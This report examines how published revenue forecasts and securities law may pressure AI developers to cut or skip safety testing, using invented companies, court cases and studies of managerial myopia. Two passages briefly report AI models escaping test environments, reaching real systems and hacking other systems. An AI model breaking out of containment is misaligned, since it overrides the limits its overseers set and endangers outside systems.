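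One judge disagreed with the majority about the risk warnings. The decision let the case continue but did not find that Facebook had committed fraud, and it left open whether shareholders could prove the rest of their claims. The judges upheld the dismissal of claims about other warnings, including one about security breaches. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dropped it in November 2024 without deciding it, so the ruling still binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

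An AI company that writes "safety testing may delay our launches" after its board has voted to delay one has the same problem as Facebook. It can easily fix this by reporting the delay. Anthropic did something similar in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). It disclosed that it had postponed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next major model by over a month while it improved its protections against theft, and warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead.

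Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken out of their test environments and reached real computer systems. If it had warned only that models might escape, buyers of its shares who later learned that models had already escaped could have sued under Section 11 without proving intent.

It is harder to know when a possible delay has become an actual one. A board vote is clear, but it may come weeks after the testers have advised against release and the launch team has stopped preparing. A warning that a release "may" be delayed becomes less accurate as the delay becomes more certain. Since a suit over a forecast usually depends on what executives knew, a tester's written warning can become evidence against the company. Managers therefore have a reason to disclose problems early, but also to discourage written warnings or put off a formal decision until after the next earnings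 call.

Outsiders rarely learn whether financial guidance influenced a company's safety decision. The minutes and messages that would show this come to light only in lawsuits that survive a motion to dismiss, because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally bars plaintiffs from demanding internal documents while a court considers that motion.

### A model withheld in week six

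Tamarack is another invented AI developer, with shares on Nasdaq and about ten times Larkspur's revenue. On April 29 it forecasts revenue of $20 billion for April through June, including $1.5 billion from a model due for release on May 18. On May 7 the board decides to withhold the model because tests show that it can help people make a biological weapon. Management now expects revenue of $18.5 billion.

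| Date | Event | What Tamarack must do |
|---|---|---|
| April 29 | Issues the forecast | Believe it, and warn specifically about safety delays |
| May 7 | Board withholds the model | Avoid trading its own shares, and stop informed insiders from trading, until the news is public; disclose promptly under Nasdaq's rule unless it can justify waiting |
| May 27 | Finance chief speaks at an investor conference | Avoid repeating the forecast, and tell no investor privately |
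| July 29 | Announces results | Report the revenue accurately and explain the shortfall without misleading investors |
| By August 9 | Files its quarterly report | Describe the decision's likely effect on later revenue, if material, and update the risk warnings |

No SEC rule requires Tamarack to issue a press release on May 7 just because it now expects to miss its forecast. But staying silent would be hard, because customers expect a launch on May 18 and analysts will ask about it. If Tamarack's website still gives the old date, that statement is now false. The safest course is to announce within a few days that the company is withholding the model and now expects about $18.5 billion.

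If Tamarack does that, shareholders have a weak case. They would have to show that management already knew on April 29 that the launch would not happen, and Tamarack could point to its specific warning about safety delays. The case would be stronger if a senior tester had told the chief executive on April 20 that the model could not safely go on sale.

CoreWeave faces a similar accusation about construction delays. It lowered its revenue guidance in November 2025, and a shareholder sued in January 2026. According to The D&O Diary's *AI Infrastructure Company Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026), the complaint relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report that a data center developer had begun flagging delays nine months before the company lowered its forecast. These are allegations, and some of the delays came from bad weather and changed designs. But a plaintiff could make the same accusation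 against Tamarack, citing the testers' warnings instead of a developer's.

If Tamarack says nothing until July 29, the outcome is less predictable. After *Macquarie*, shareholders would have to identify a statement that the silence made misleading. They could point to the April forecast, but Tamarack would probably have had no duty to update it under *Burlington* and *Stransky*.

The worst choice is for the finance chief to tell the May 27 conference that the quarter is on track. That would be a new statement, and the finance chief would know it was false. Warning that a delay "may" occur would not help much, since it already has. Suppose investors buy 200 million shares between the conference and July 29, and still hold them when the truth comes out that day and the price falls from $100 to $90. At $10 a share, they could claim roughly $2 billion, more than Tamarack would have earned from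 the model in the quarter. If Tamarack had announced the decision in May, its shares might have fallen just as far, but no one would have bought them because of a false assurance.

But honest disclosure does not prevent lawsuits. ZoomInfo, which sells business data to sales teams, lowered its forecast for the year on May 12, 2026. Its shares fell about 33%, and a shareholder sued on June 25, accepting that the company's AI products were real but alleging that management had concealed how AI was hurting its older subscription business. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related Securities Litigation Continues to Evolve* (2026) counted it as the fourteenth AI-related securities class action of the year. Shareholders can also sue over spending forecasts. One sued Oracle in February 2026 after its capital spending plans worried analysts and one of its lenders reportedly withdrew, according to The D&O Diary's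 *Oracle Hit with Massive AI Infrastructure-Related Securities Suit* (2026).

The largest count of such cases suggests that disappointing sales prompt them more often than overstated technology does. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the economic consulting firm CRA, identified 87 class actions filed between 2021 and March 2026. Of these, 67 included claims about demand for AI products or the money they would earn, and 37 included claims that a company had exaggerated its AI capabilities ("AI washing"). Limitations or failures of AI came up in 25, and risk warnings in 24. Many complaints made several of these claims.

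Most of the companies in CRA's sample had lost much more value than Tamarack would. The median fall was 58% from the company's highest market value in the period covered by the suit, and the smallest was 13%. These falls include general market declines, and lawyers may find a 10% loss worth pursuing at a company worth a trillion dollars. Still, a short, openly announced pause does not resemble the typical case.

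### The same decision under EU law

European Union law would give Tamarack less time. Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to publish "as soon as possible" any inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on the share price. The May 7 decision would almost certainly qualify. US law has no equally general disclosure requirement.

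A company may delay publication to protect its legitimate interests if it can keep the information confidential. Until June 2026, it also had to ensure that the delay would not mislead the public. Amendments that took effect that month instead require that the withheld information not contrast with the company's latest public announcement on the same subject. A forecast of $20 billion contrasts with an internal expectation of $18.5 billion, so Tamarack would have to publish a warning.

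The same amendments removed the duty to publish the intermediate steps of a long process, such as a negotiation. This could let a company keep the preliminary findings of a long safety review private until it reaches a decision. The change also reduces the uncertainty about when a company must disclose a possible delay.

Under EU rules, guidance thus makes it harder to pause quietly, because a company that has issued a forecast loses the option to delay announcing the pause. But the rule adds no penalty for pausing, and managers don't have to choose between announcing early and announcing late. The rule has little direct effect on the leading US developers, since it covers companies that have sought or approved trading of their shares on an EU market.

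### A company that promised caution and released anyway

Now suppose Tamarack had told investors it would not sell a model until the model passed its biological-weapons tests. On May 7 the tests are incomplete, but the board approves the launch so the company can reach $20 billion. Tamarack meets its forecast in July. In September, journalists reveal that the company skipped the tests, and its shares fall 15%.

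Whether shareholders can sue successfully depends mostly on how Tamarack worded its promise:

| Statement to investors | Likely treatment in court |
|---|---|
| "We are committed to developing AI responsibly" | Usually too vague to be false |
| "We intend to complete these tests before future releases" | A plan for the future, which the safe harbor can cover |
| "We complete these tests before every release" | A statement of fact, and false if the company skips them |
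| "This model passed all our tests" | A statement of fact about one model, and the easiest to disprove |

The Facebook decision illustrates how courts treat vague statements. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims about the company's goals of transparency and control, but revived some claims about its assurances that users controlled their data.

The safe harbor's definition of a forward-looking statement includes management's plans for its products, so a promise to test future models can receive the same protection as a revenue forecast. If Tamarack meant the promise in April and abandoned it in May, shareholders would have trouble proving that an executive knew in April that it was false. They would have a better case if the company repeated the promise in its August report after breaking it. The same applies to a company that leaves a safety framework on its website after it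 stops following the framework.

Section 11 is stricter. If a prospectus says the company completes certain tests before every release, and this is untrue when the sale goes ahead, buyers can sue without showing that anyone lied. Anthropic's wording about possible delays is more cautious than such a statement. Its stated purpose of responsible development is probably too general to support such a suit by itself. Its directors may owe separate duties because it is a public benefit corporation.

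Anthropic has been unusually frank about the dangers of AI, which could also matter in court. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A company that has described a danger in detail can't easily argue later that it didn't know about it. But the same descriptions make it harder for shareholders to argue that they bought without knowing the risk.

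Securities law enforces safety promises only weakly, because investors can recover only the losses that a lie caused them. Even a clear lie about safety may not lead to a successful shareholder suit. If an untested model sells well and nothing goes wrong, the shares may rise, leaving investors with no loss to recover. Damages also depend on how far the share price falls, not on how many people the model put at risk.

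Securities law does not enforce revenue forecasts any more strongly than commitments to test. But investors see a missed forecast in the next set of results, whereas a skipped test may never become public. That difference could push a company toward release.

A few shareholder suits directly challenge companies' safety claims, mostly about self-driving cars. An investor suit over General Motors' statements about its Cruise driverless cars went forward in reduced form, according to Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026). Jacobsen and Liu's *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* discusses *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, in which shareholders challenged Tesla's statements about the timing, capabilities and safety of its self-driving technology. In August 2025, another shareholder sued Tesla in Texas, alleging that it had concealed the dangers of its self-driving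 vehicles, including its new robotaxis.

No comparable shareholder suit against Anthropic over its safety statements appeared in news coverage before early December 2026, but its shares had been trading for only about two weeks by then. The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in 2024, against two investment advisers rather than a developer of advanced models. In 2025 one of its enforcement lawyers said the agency's new cyber and emerging technologies unit was prioritizing misuse of AI. Corso (2026) reported in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* that the agency's chairman has considered giving companies more protection from shareholder suits.

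State officials and nonprofits have been more active, and they rely on consumer law. On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and affiliated companies over their AI system, Grok, which allegedly produced sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Oregon alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features and failed to disclose known risks (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). A company spokesperson replied that the people responsible had deliberately circumvented Grok's safeguards and that the company had acted promptly to tighten them.

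Eleven days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI subsidiaries in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. The plaintiffs want a court order, not compensation for shareholders. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent Anthropic a compulsory demand for information, partly about the safety and security of its products.

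These cases do not depend on a fall in share price, so they can be brought against a company that released a dangerous model and still met its forecast. Oregon's claim about misrepresented safety features is the closest to Tamarack's broken promise, but Oregon seeks to protect consumers rather than shareholders.

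## How can a published forecast raise the cost of a pause?

Companies can legally miss a forecast they made honestly, so most of the pressure a forecast puts on a safety decision must come from investors, boards, lenders and employees. A simple decision rule separates that pressure from the ordinary cost of lost sales.

### The decision with and without a forecast

Take a company that cares only about its own money and has found a possible danger in a model it is about to sell. It gains from a pause if

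p × H × s > L

where p is the chance that the pause averts the harm, H is the size of the harm in dollars, s is the share of the harm that the company itself would bear, and L is the profit it loses by pausing.

Suppose Tamarack, the invented developer with a $20 billion quarterly forecast, fears that its new model could cause $200 billion of damage. Tamarack would bear a quarter of that through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. If another week of testing has a 1% chance of averting the damage, the week is worth $500 million to the company and $2 billion to society as a whole. The delay would cost Tamarack $120 million in profit, so it pauses.

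A published forecast adds a penalty, K, for falling short of it. If the pause turns a quarter that would have met the forecast into one that misses it, the rule becomes

p × H × s > L + K

If K is $600 million, the week of testing has to be worth more than $720 million to Tamarack to justify a pause. It is worth only $500 million, so the company releases the model on time, even though the danger is the same as before. More precisely, the forecast adds to the cost of a pause K times the amount by which the pause increases the chance of a miss. If Tamarack already had a 30% chance of missing because of slow sales, and a pause would make the miss certain, the forecast adds 70% of K. If Tamarack was already certain to miss, the forecast adds nothing.

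Even a company that has published no forecast can give a danger too little weight, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. If Tamarack is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders would bear at most 5% of a $20 trillion catastrophe, and a catastrophe ten times worse would not make them more willing to pause. Nolan reported that Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks", which include harms of this kind. Directors of a public benefit corporation may also count harm to other people, which has the same effect in the rule as a larger s.

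### What makes up the penalty

When a company misses a forecast, its share price usually falls. Only part of that fall belongs in K, because L already covers the part that reflects lost profit. Michel (2013), in *Stock Market Overreaction to Management Earnings Forecasts*, found that when managers issued forecasts worse than investors expected, the shares fell by 5.9% after allowing for normal market movements, then regained 1.9% over two months. About a third of the fall was therefore an overreaction.

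A temporary fall in the share price costs the company money only if it sells or gives out shares while the price is low. Suppose Tamarack's shares trade 2% too low for two months, during which it sells $20 billion of new shares to pay for data centers and gives employees shares worth $5 billion. It has to issue about 2% more shares than it would have at the correct price, which costs existing shareholders roughly $500 million. Adding $100 million for expected legal costs brings K to $600 million. If Tamarack didn't need to sell new shares, K would be about $200 million.

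A longer fall in the share price does more damage. Employees who hold shares may leave for a competitor, and investors who no longer trust the company's forecasts may charge more for capital. Quinto lists cheaper capital among the benefits of guidance, because guidance narrows the gap between what managers and investors know. A company that loses its credibility also loses some of that benefit.

The penalty may be larger for fast-growing companies. The accounting researchers Douglas Skinner and Richard Sloan reported in 2002 that growth stocks fall disproportionately when earnings disappoint. Investors pay for growth stocks because they expect profits to rise for many years, so one bad quarter can change their view of all those years. AI developers fit this description well. But later researchers, who controlled for the size of the surprise and company characteristics, found little evidence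 that a narrow miss causes an outsized fall, even among high-growth companies. A small miss may therefore cost shareholders little.

There is better evidence that executives are penalized for narrow misses. In *CEO and CFO Career Consequences to Missing Quarterly Earnings Benchmarks*, Srinivasan (2008) summarized a study he wrote with two co-authors. They examined more than 11,000 company-years at large and mid-sized US companies from 1993 to 2004, and compared executives whose companies missed the consensus estimate with other executives, controlling for share returns, profitability and the size of the miss.

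| Chief executive's outcome, compared with no misses | Two misses in a year | Four misses in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Lower by 14% of salary | Lower by 28% of salary |
| New grant of shares and options | 24% smaller | 48% smaller |
| Chance of dismissal (normally 3%) | 0.61 percentage points higher | 1.51 percentage points higher |

These penalties are for missing analysts' forecasts, which exist even when a company gives no guidance. But the penalties were worse at companies that gave guidance. Quinto (2020) cites two studies of guidance itself. One links inaccurate guidance to a higher chance that the chief executive leaves, and the other links it to lower pay.

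A narrow miss seems to hurt executives about as much as a wide one, according to Financial Executives International's *CFO Earnings Forecast*, which describes a later version of Srinivasan's study. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2022) compared companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts with companies that just missed them. Top executives at the companies that just met them earned 3.6% more and were 3.6 percentage points less likely to leave the following year. About 12% normally leave each year. Terry warns that the comparison does not show that the miss caused the difference.

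These sums are small compared with Tamarack's $600 million, but the people who make the decision bear them personally. A chief executive who owns 0.1% of Tamarack and receives $20 million in new shares each year would see the value of that stake fall by about $120,000 from a week's lost profit. If two missed quarters shrink the yearly grant by 24%, the executive loses another $4.8 million. A founder who owns 5% would lose $6 million from the week's delay alone and has less reason to worry about a bonus. K can therefore be much larger than L for a hired executive, but may be smaller for a founder.

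Boards may deliberately keep the penalty for missing a profit forecast. In Terry's theoretical model, the board uses it to restrain managers who want to spend more on research than shareholders would like. He estimates that this discipline raises a company's value by about 1%. A board could see guidance as a similar check on managers who blame a poor product on safety testing. Such a check benefits shareholders, but the people a rushed release might harm have no vote on the board.

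### Why investors may not believe the explanation

Tamarack could avoid much of the penalty if investors could verify why its quarter was weak. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models the case where they can't.

In his model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which changes gradually, and a random part that lasts one period. Investors see only the total, so when earnings are high, they reasonably expect higher earnings later, and the share price rises. Managers care partly about today's share price, and they can raise this period's earnings by "borrowing" from the next, for example by skipping a worthwhile investment or spending less on looking after customers. Each extra dollar they borrow reduces later earnings by more than the one before, and outsiders cannot see how much they borrow.

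Managers borrow until

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

The left side is the amount of next period's earnings that managers give up for the last dollar they borrow. On the right side, r is the discount rate, π is the weight managers put on today's share price, and α is how much investors raise their forecast of future earnings for each extra dollar today. If managers ignore today's price, π is zero and they give up no more than 1 + r, which is best for the company. With a discount rate of 10%, a π of 10% and an α of 20%, they give up $1.47 next year for an extra dollar now, when they should give up at most $1.10.

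In the model, investors know that managers borrow, so they mark down every company's earnings to allow for it. Managers can't easily stop, because a company that stopped borrowing would be marked down too and would look weaker than it is. Rajagopal (2011), in *Myopic Managerial Behaviour Induced by Financial Reporting*, describes a survey of 401 finance chiefs at listed US companies. He and his colleagues asked whether a finance chief could tell analysts, in effect, "I know how to manage earnings to meet your estimate, but I won't." None of the finance chiefs thought this would work.

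An AI developer can bring sales into the current quarter by cutting safety tests short. Any resulting loss would come later, through an incident or the model's withdrawal. Investors would struggle to notice the cut. Rajagopal writes that finance chiefs who trim research budgets avoid going below the previous year's figure, because that would be too obvious. Instead, they spend less than they otherwise would have, and only they know that amount. Similarly, if a developer tested its last model for six weeks and its testers asked for ten weeks for the next one, it could give them seven and still tell the public that it was testing for longer.

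If a company does pause, investors may suspect that its model is poor or that customers don't want it. Suppose Tamarack holds its model back past the end of June and loses $1.5 billion in revenue, which reduces its profit by $750 million. If the delay is for safety, Tamarack loses that profit once. If customers don't want the model, it may lose $3 billion in profit every year, which is worth about $30 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Investors who think there is a 20% chance of weak demand would therefore take an extra $6 billion off the company's value. Tamarack's managers can explain that the model is in testing, but managers with an unpopular model would be tempted to give the same explanation.

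*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2022) takes a more favorable view of companies that cut investment to hit a forecast. In its model, a company with a temporary problem cuts investment to show investors that it is healthy. The cuts are too expensive for a company with lasting damage to copy, so investors learn something from them, unlike in Stein's model. A healthy AI developer might likewise release an AI model on schedule to show investors that it is healthy. This would help investors value its shares, but it wouldn't make the AI model any safer.

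Stein's model contains no published forecast. Quinto asks whether guidance makes managers care more about current earnings, which would raise π. Rajagopal thinks it can, because a finance chief who gives analysts a number early in the quarter gets "locked into" delivering it. Guidance could also raise α. If Tamarack misses an analyst's estimate, investors may decide the analyst was wrong, but missing its own forecast suggests that something has changed inside the company.

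The pressure depends on which results investors care about. Aghion and Stein (2008) study how a company's choice between growth and profit margins interacts with the way the stock market values it. If investors judge AI developers mainly on revenue growth, managers have more reason to protect launch dates and little reason to cut the safety team's budget, since cutting it would raise profit but not sales.

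### Seven days or ninety

Tamarack's new model is due on May 18 and should bring in $1.5 billion by June 30, about $34 million a day. Assume the company is on course for exactly $20 billion, never recovers sales lost during a delay, and would have kept half of the lost revenue as profit. K is $600 million for a miss of any size. The potential harm is still $200 billion, of which Tamarack would bear a quarter.

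| | 7-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for April–June | $19.76 billion | $18.50 billion |
| Lost profit (L) | $0.12 billion | $1.53 billion |
| Penalty for missing the forecast (K) | $0.60 billion | $0.60 billion |
| Chance of averting the harm that justifies the delay, without a forecast | 0.24% | 3.06% |
| The same chance, with the forecast | 1.44% | 4.26% |

The forecast makes the test for a week's delay six times as strict, but the test for a 90-day delay only 1.4 times as strict, because the first lost day triggers the whole penalty. The longer delay also reduces July-to-September revenue by about $1.6 billion, but Tamarack has not yet given a forecast for that quarter and can allow for the delay when it does.

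The danger is therefore that a company will skip a short, cheap check near the end of a quarter. But once managers accept that they will miss the forecast, it gives them no reason to hurry, and they may as well test for as long as the testers want.

Two other assumptions would weaken this result. One is that the penalty, K, grows with the size of the miss, as the doubts about Skinner and Sloan's finding suggest it does for share prices. If K were 40 cents for each dollar of missing revenue, the week's delay would need only a 0.43% chance of averting the harm. The 90-day figure would not change, since 40% of $1.5 billion is also $600 million.

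Tamarack might also be able to make up a small shortfall by offering customers discounts to buy other products before June 30. A week's delay leaves it $240 million short, about 1% of its revenue. If the discounts cost $100 million in profit, the company would offer them rather than incur a $600 million penalty, and the week's delay would need a 0.44% chance. Discounts could not make up a $1.5 billion shortfall. The forecast may therefore most discourage delays of two or three weeks, which are too long to offset with discounts but still cost little compared with K.

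An annual forecast would shift the pressure from short pauses to longer ones. If Tamarack forecast revenue of $84 billion for the year, give or take 1%, the revenue lost to a week's delay would fit well within that margin, but the roughly $3.1 billion lost to a 90-day delay would not.

### When a forecast turns into bills

A company that withdraws a forecast still owes the money it promised on the basis of that forecast. Suppose Tamarack plans for $100 billion in sales next year. It reserves enough computing capacity to serve those sales, hires people to make the sales and support customers, and borrows to build a data center. By the time its testers find a problem, suppliers, employees and lenders all expect payment.

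Fixed payments raise L even if K stays the same. If Tamarack pays only for the computing it uses, a week's delay loses $240 million in revenue but saves $120 million in costs. If it owes the $120 million anyway, the delay costs the full $240 million. This alone doubles the minimum chance of averting the harm needed to justify a week's delay, from 0.24% to 0.48%. Tamarack could recover some of the money by using the idle computers for safety tests or renting them out.

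Debt can add a second threshold. Lenders often set conditions, called covenants, that let them demand early repayment or better terms if the borrower's results fall too low. If Tamarack's loan required revenue of at least $19 billion a quarter, a week's delay would leave it safely above that minimum, but a 90-day delay would not. Debt therefore discourages long delays, whereas guidance has its strongest effect on short ones.

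Anthropic has the same mismatch between fixed costs and uncertain sales. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), about 80% of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, equal to around 2% of its minimum commitments to cloud providers.

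The company told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments. It also said it expects its growth rate to decline. Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments, in return for lower prices. Such contracts would reduce the revenue lost in a delay, because fewer customers could leave while it lasted.

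Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in those six months, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it halted training, it would have to find another use for a lot of computing capacity. It could serve more customers or do more safety research, but only the extra customers would help cover the cost of that capacity.

OpenAI has been spending much further ahead of its revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites a leaked financial statement for 2025 that shows revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with nearly half of those costs going to Microsoft. A company with such a gap needs new money from investors. In Stein's model this need raises π, because managers who must soon sell shares have to care about today's price.

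But guidance causes little of this. Anthropic signed its computing contracts before it went public, based on its internal plans. A published forecast adds to the cost of a pause if it helps a company borrow more than it otherwise could, or if managers sign larger contracts to show that they believe their forecast.

### Making room in advance

Guidance can also reduce the cost of a pause, because companies can use it to lower analysts' forecasts in advance. Quinto credits this point to Matsumoto (2002), and Richardson et al. (2001) call the practice the "earnings guidance game". In Quinto's results, companies that regularly gave quarterly guidance were more likely to meet analysts' final forecast for the quarter than the first one.

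Suppose Tamarack had forecast $19.6 billion in April instead of $20 billion, and explained that it was leaving room for safety tests. The $400 million cushion covers a delay of 11 days. A week's delay then carries no penalty, and Tamarack again pauses if the chance of averting the harm is above 0.24%. The cushion helps with the short delays that a quarterly forecast discourages most, but not with a 90-day delay.

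Investors may not reward the company for its caution. Downing and Sharpe (2003) found no evidence that companies help their share price by releasing bad news early, and in many cases their efforts to lower expectations backfired. Rajagopal adds that analysts treat frequent downward revisions as a sign of weak management. But Tamarack bears the cost of its cushion in April, before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, so that cost cannot influence the decision to pause in May. If Tamarack waits until May 7 to lower its forecast, the fall in its share price is a cost of pausing, which managers will weigh against the danger.

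Investors can also learn to adjust for the cushion. If Tamarack sets its forecast $400 million too low every quarter, analysts will add that amount back and the consensus estimate will return to $20 billion. After a week's delay, the company would then meet its own forecast but still miss the consensus estimate. It would do better to state the launch date it assumed and how many days it allowed for testing, so that analysts know why the forecast is lower.

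Managers may also prefer to keep the cushion for themselves. If the model launches on time, Tamarack beats its forecast by $400 million, and executives whose bonuses depend on the forecast benefit. After a run of such successes, a later miss costs them more. Srinivasan and his co-authors found larger bonus cuts at companies that had consistently met expectations before.

### When the penalty is close to zero

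K is smallest if investors can check the company's explanation. If an outside evaluator confirms that a model failed a dangerous-capability test, investors have a reason to rule out weak demand, and Stein's problem mostly disappears. The evaluator would have to be independent, because a company with a poor model might pay for a report that the model was too powerful to release.

Very strong results also make it easier to pause. If Tamarack's older models had sold so well that it was heading for $22 billion, it could delay the new one for 90 days and still beat its forecast by $500 million. Aghamolla and colleagues predict that companies with strong enough businesses don't need to cut investment to show that they are healthy. But this protection is weakest after a bad quarter, when a company may be most eager to launch.

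K also shrinks if one quarter reveals little about a company's future. Stein gives the example of start-ups whose profits depend on a product they have not yet developed, and quotes a joke among analysts that they don't worry about such companies' earnings "until they turn positive". That may once have described AI developers, but it is harder to apply to Anthropic, which already has billions of dollars in quarterly revenue.

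Finally, managers can ignore a fall in the share price if the company has plenty of cash and nobody can remove them for it. Anthropic has large cash reserves, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. According to its prospectus, a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who buy its ordinary shares cannot vote out the board or sell the company to a rival after a bad quarter. But if Anthropic has to sell new shares to pay for more computing capacity, its managers will have to care about the share price.

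## Do companies cut safety or long-term spending to meet forecasts?

Many companies seem to cut safety or long-term spending to meet forecasts. Most finance chiefs say they would cut spending to reach a profit target. Companies that just meet analysts' forecasts have higher worker injury rates and slower growth in research budgets than companies that just miss. But most of this evidence concerns analysts' forecasts, and studies of guidance itself have conflicting results.

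### What finance chiefs say they would sacrifice

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 financial executives what their company might do if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said it would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value, and 39% said it would offer customers incentives to buy sooner. Only 8% said it would change its accounting assumptions. One finance chief explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't easily challenge its ordinary business decisions.

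Technology companies were more willing than others to take each of the three business measures. Of their executives, 90% would cut discretionary spending, 72% would delay a project and 63% would offer incentives.

The executives also considered a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%, so it was worth doing. The project would lower the current quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and the consensus estimate was $1.90. The table shows the average chance that their company would go ahead.

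| Earnings without the project | Earnings with it | All companies | Little guidance | Much guidance | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 64% | 56% | 51% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 46% |

The project and its cost are the same in the first two rows, but in the second, going ahead means missing the forecast. The average chance of going ahead is 21 percentage points lower there.

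This part of the survey mainly tests pressure from analysts' estimates, but it also gives a little evidence on guidance. When the project would make the company miss the estimate, the chance of going ahead fell by 23 percentage points at companies that gave a lot of guidance and by 17 points at those that gave little. Guidance may not explain the difference, because companies that give more of it also tend to grow faster and have more analysts covering them.

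If every miss brought the same penalty, a company already 50 cents short should be as willing to invest as one that can still meet the forecast. But in the lower rows, the average chance of investing fell to 52%. Managers may think that a bigger miss is penalized more, or they may save money whenever results are bad. If they expect bigger penalties for bigger misses, a forecast discourages long safety delays more than the fixed penalty in the Tamarack example implied. However, executives at large companies that gave guidance and had many analysts were among the most likely to become more willing to invest as the shortfall grew. Microsoft and Amazon are companies of that kind.

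Only about 10% of the executives who received the survey replied, and they described what they might do rather than what they had done. Executives at private companies gave the second case a 63% chance, close to the 59% at public ones, even though private companies rarely have analysts' estimates to meet. Some of the answers may reflect a general habit of hitting targets, although only 46 private companies took part. Graham and colleagues also didn't ask about safety. The closest item was maintenance, but the same question also covered research and advertising.

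### Do companies that give guidance spend less on research?

Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang (2005) studied guidance directly in *Earnings Guidance and Managerial Myopia*. They counted how often 989 US companies issued quarterly earnings forecasts between 2001 and 2003, then compared the third of each industry that did so most often with the third that did so least often. On average, the 309 companies in the first group issued forecasts in almost 10 of the 12 quarters, and the 340 in the second group did so in about one.

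Companies that issued guidance frequently spent an average of 4.8% of their assets on research and development each year, compared with 6.3% for those that issued it occasionally. Much of the gap came from differences in size, industry and growth prospects. After Cheng and colleagues allowed for these, the frequent guiders' spending was still lower by 0.68 percentage points, a difference of more than 10%. If guidance were unrelated to research spending, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 20.

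Frequent guiders' return on assets also grew more slowly over the same three years. Research usually takes longer than that to pay off, so lower research spending is unlikely to have caused the slower growth. Poor prospects could explain both the lower spending and the slower growth. A company that expects weak results has reason to trim its research budget and to issue frequent forecasts so that the results don't surprise investors. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

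Their other results suggest that guidance can make cuts less necessary. Frequent guiders met or beat the final consensus estimate 86% of the time, compared with 75% for occasional guiders. Against the consensus at the start of the quarter, they did slightly worse, at 50% compared with 53%. The frequent guiders' advantage came from analysts lowering their forecasts during the quarter, not from better earnings.

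Quinto reached the opposite conclusion about research, using a later sample of 63,331 company-quarters from 2003 to 2015. Companies that gave guidance for at least 12 quarters in a row were less likely to underinvest in research than companies that gave none for that long. She weighted the sample so that the two groups matched in size, profitability, number of analysts and other measurable characteristics. Over the next three and five years, the companies that gave guidance also had higher share returns, return on assets and operating cash flow, but similar sales growth.

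Quinto did find signs of a shorter outlook at companies that give guidance, such as more short-term language in their annual reports. She concludes that guidance may turn managers' attention to the current quarter without harming long-term performance. However, her weighting cannot correct for differences between companies that she didn't measure. Finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues that guidance suits stable companies that are confident of meeting their forecasts. Such companies might have performed better even without giving guidance.

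The two samples also come from different periods. Cheng and colleagues' data begin just after October 2000, when Regulation FD barred companies from giving guidance privately to selected analysts. *Quarterly earnings guidance and real earnings management* (García Osma, Guillamón Saorín and Mercado, 2022) notes that companies that started public guidance because of the rule differed from other guiders in their investors, analysts and financing needs. Many of these companies soon stopped giving guidance. Results from 2001 to 2003 may therefore have little bearing on companies that give guidance today.

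García Osma and colleagues also tested guidance directly, on US companies from 2003 to 2017. They measured real earnings management, which means business decisions made to change reported profit, such as cutting discretionary spending, discounting to bring sales forward, or overproducing to spread fixed factory costs over more units. To separate the effect of guidance from the reasons for giving it, they looked at companies that lost analysts because brokerage firms downsized. Some of these companies responded by issuing guidance, probably to keep investors informed rather than to set an easy target. This guidance reduced real earnings management.

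They found the opposite pattern in some of the comparison companies. Guidance appeared to be a problem when companies gave it only occasionally, when it contained good news, and when the pressure on earnings was high. An AI developer would fit that description if investors expected rapid growth and its first forecast promised even more. García Osma and colleagues caution that they cannot completely rule out selection, because a company still chooses whether to respond to the loss of an analyst by issuing guidance.

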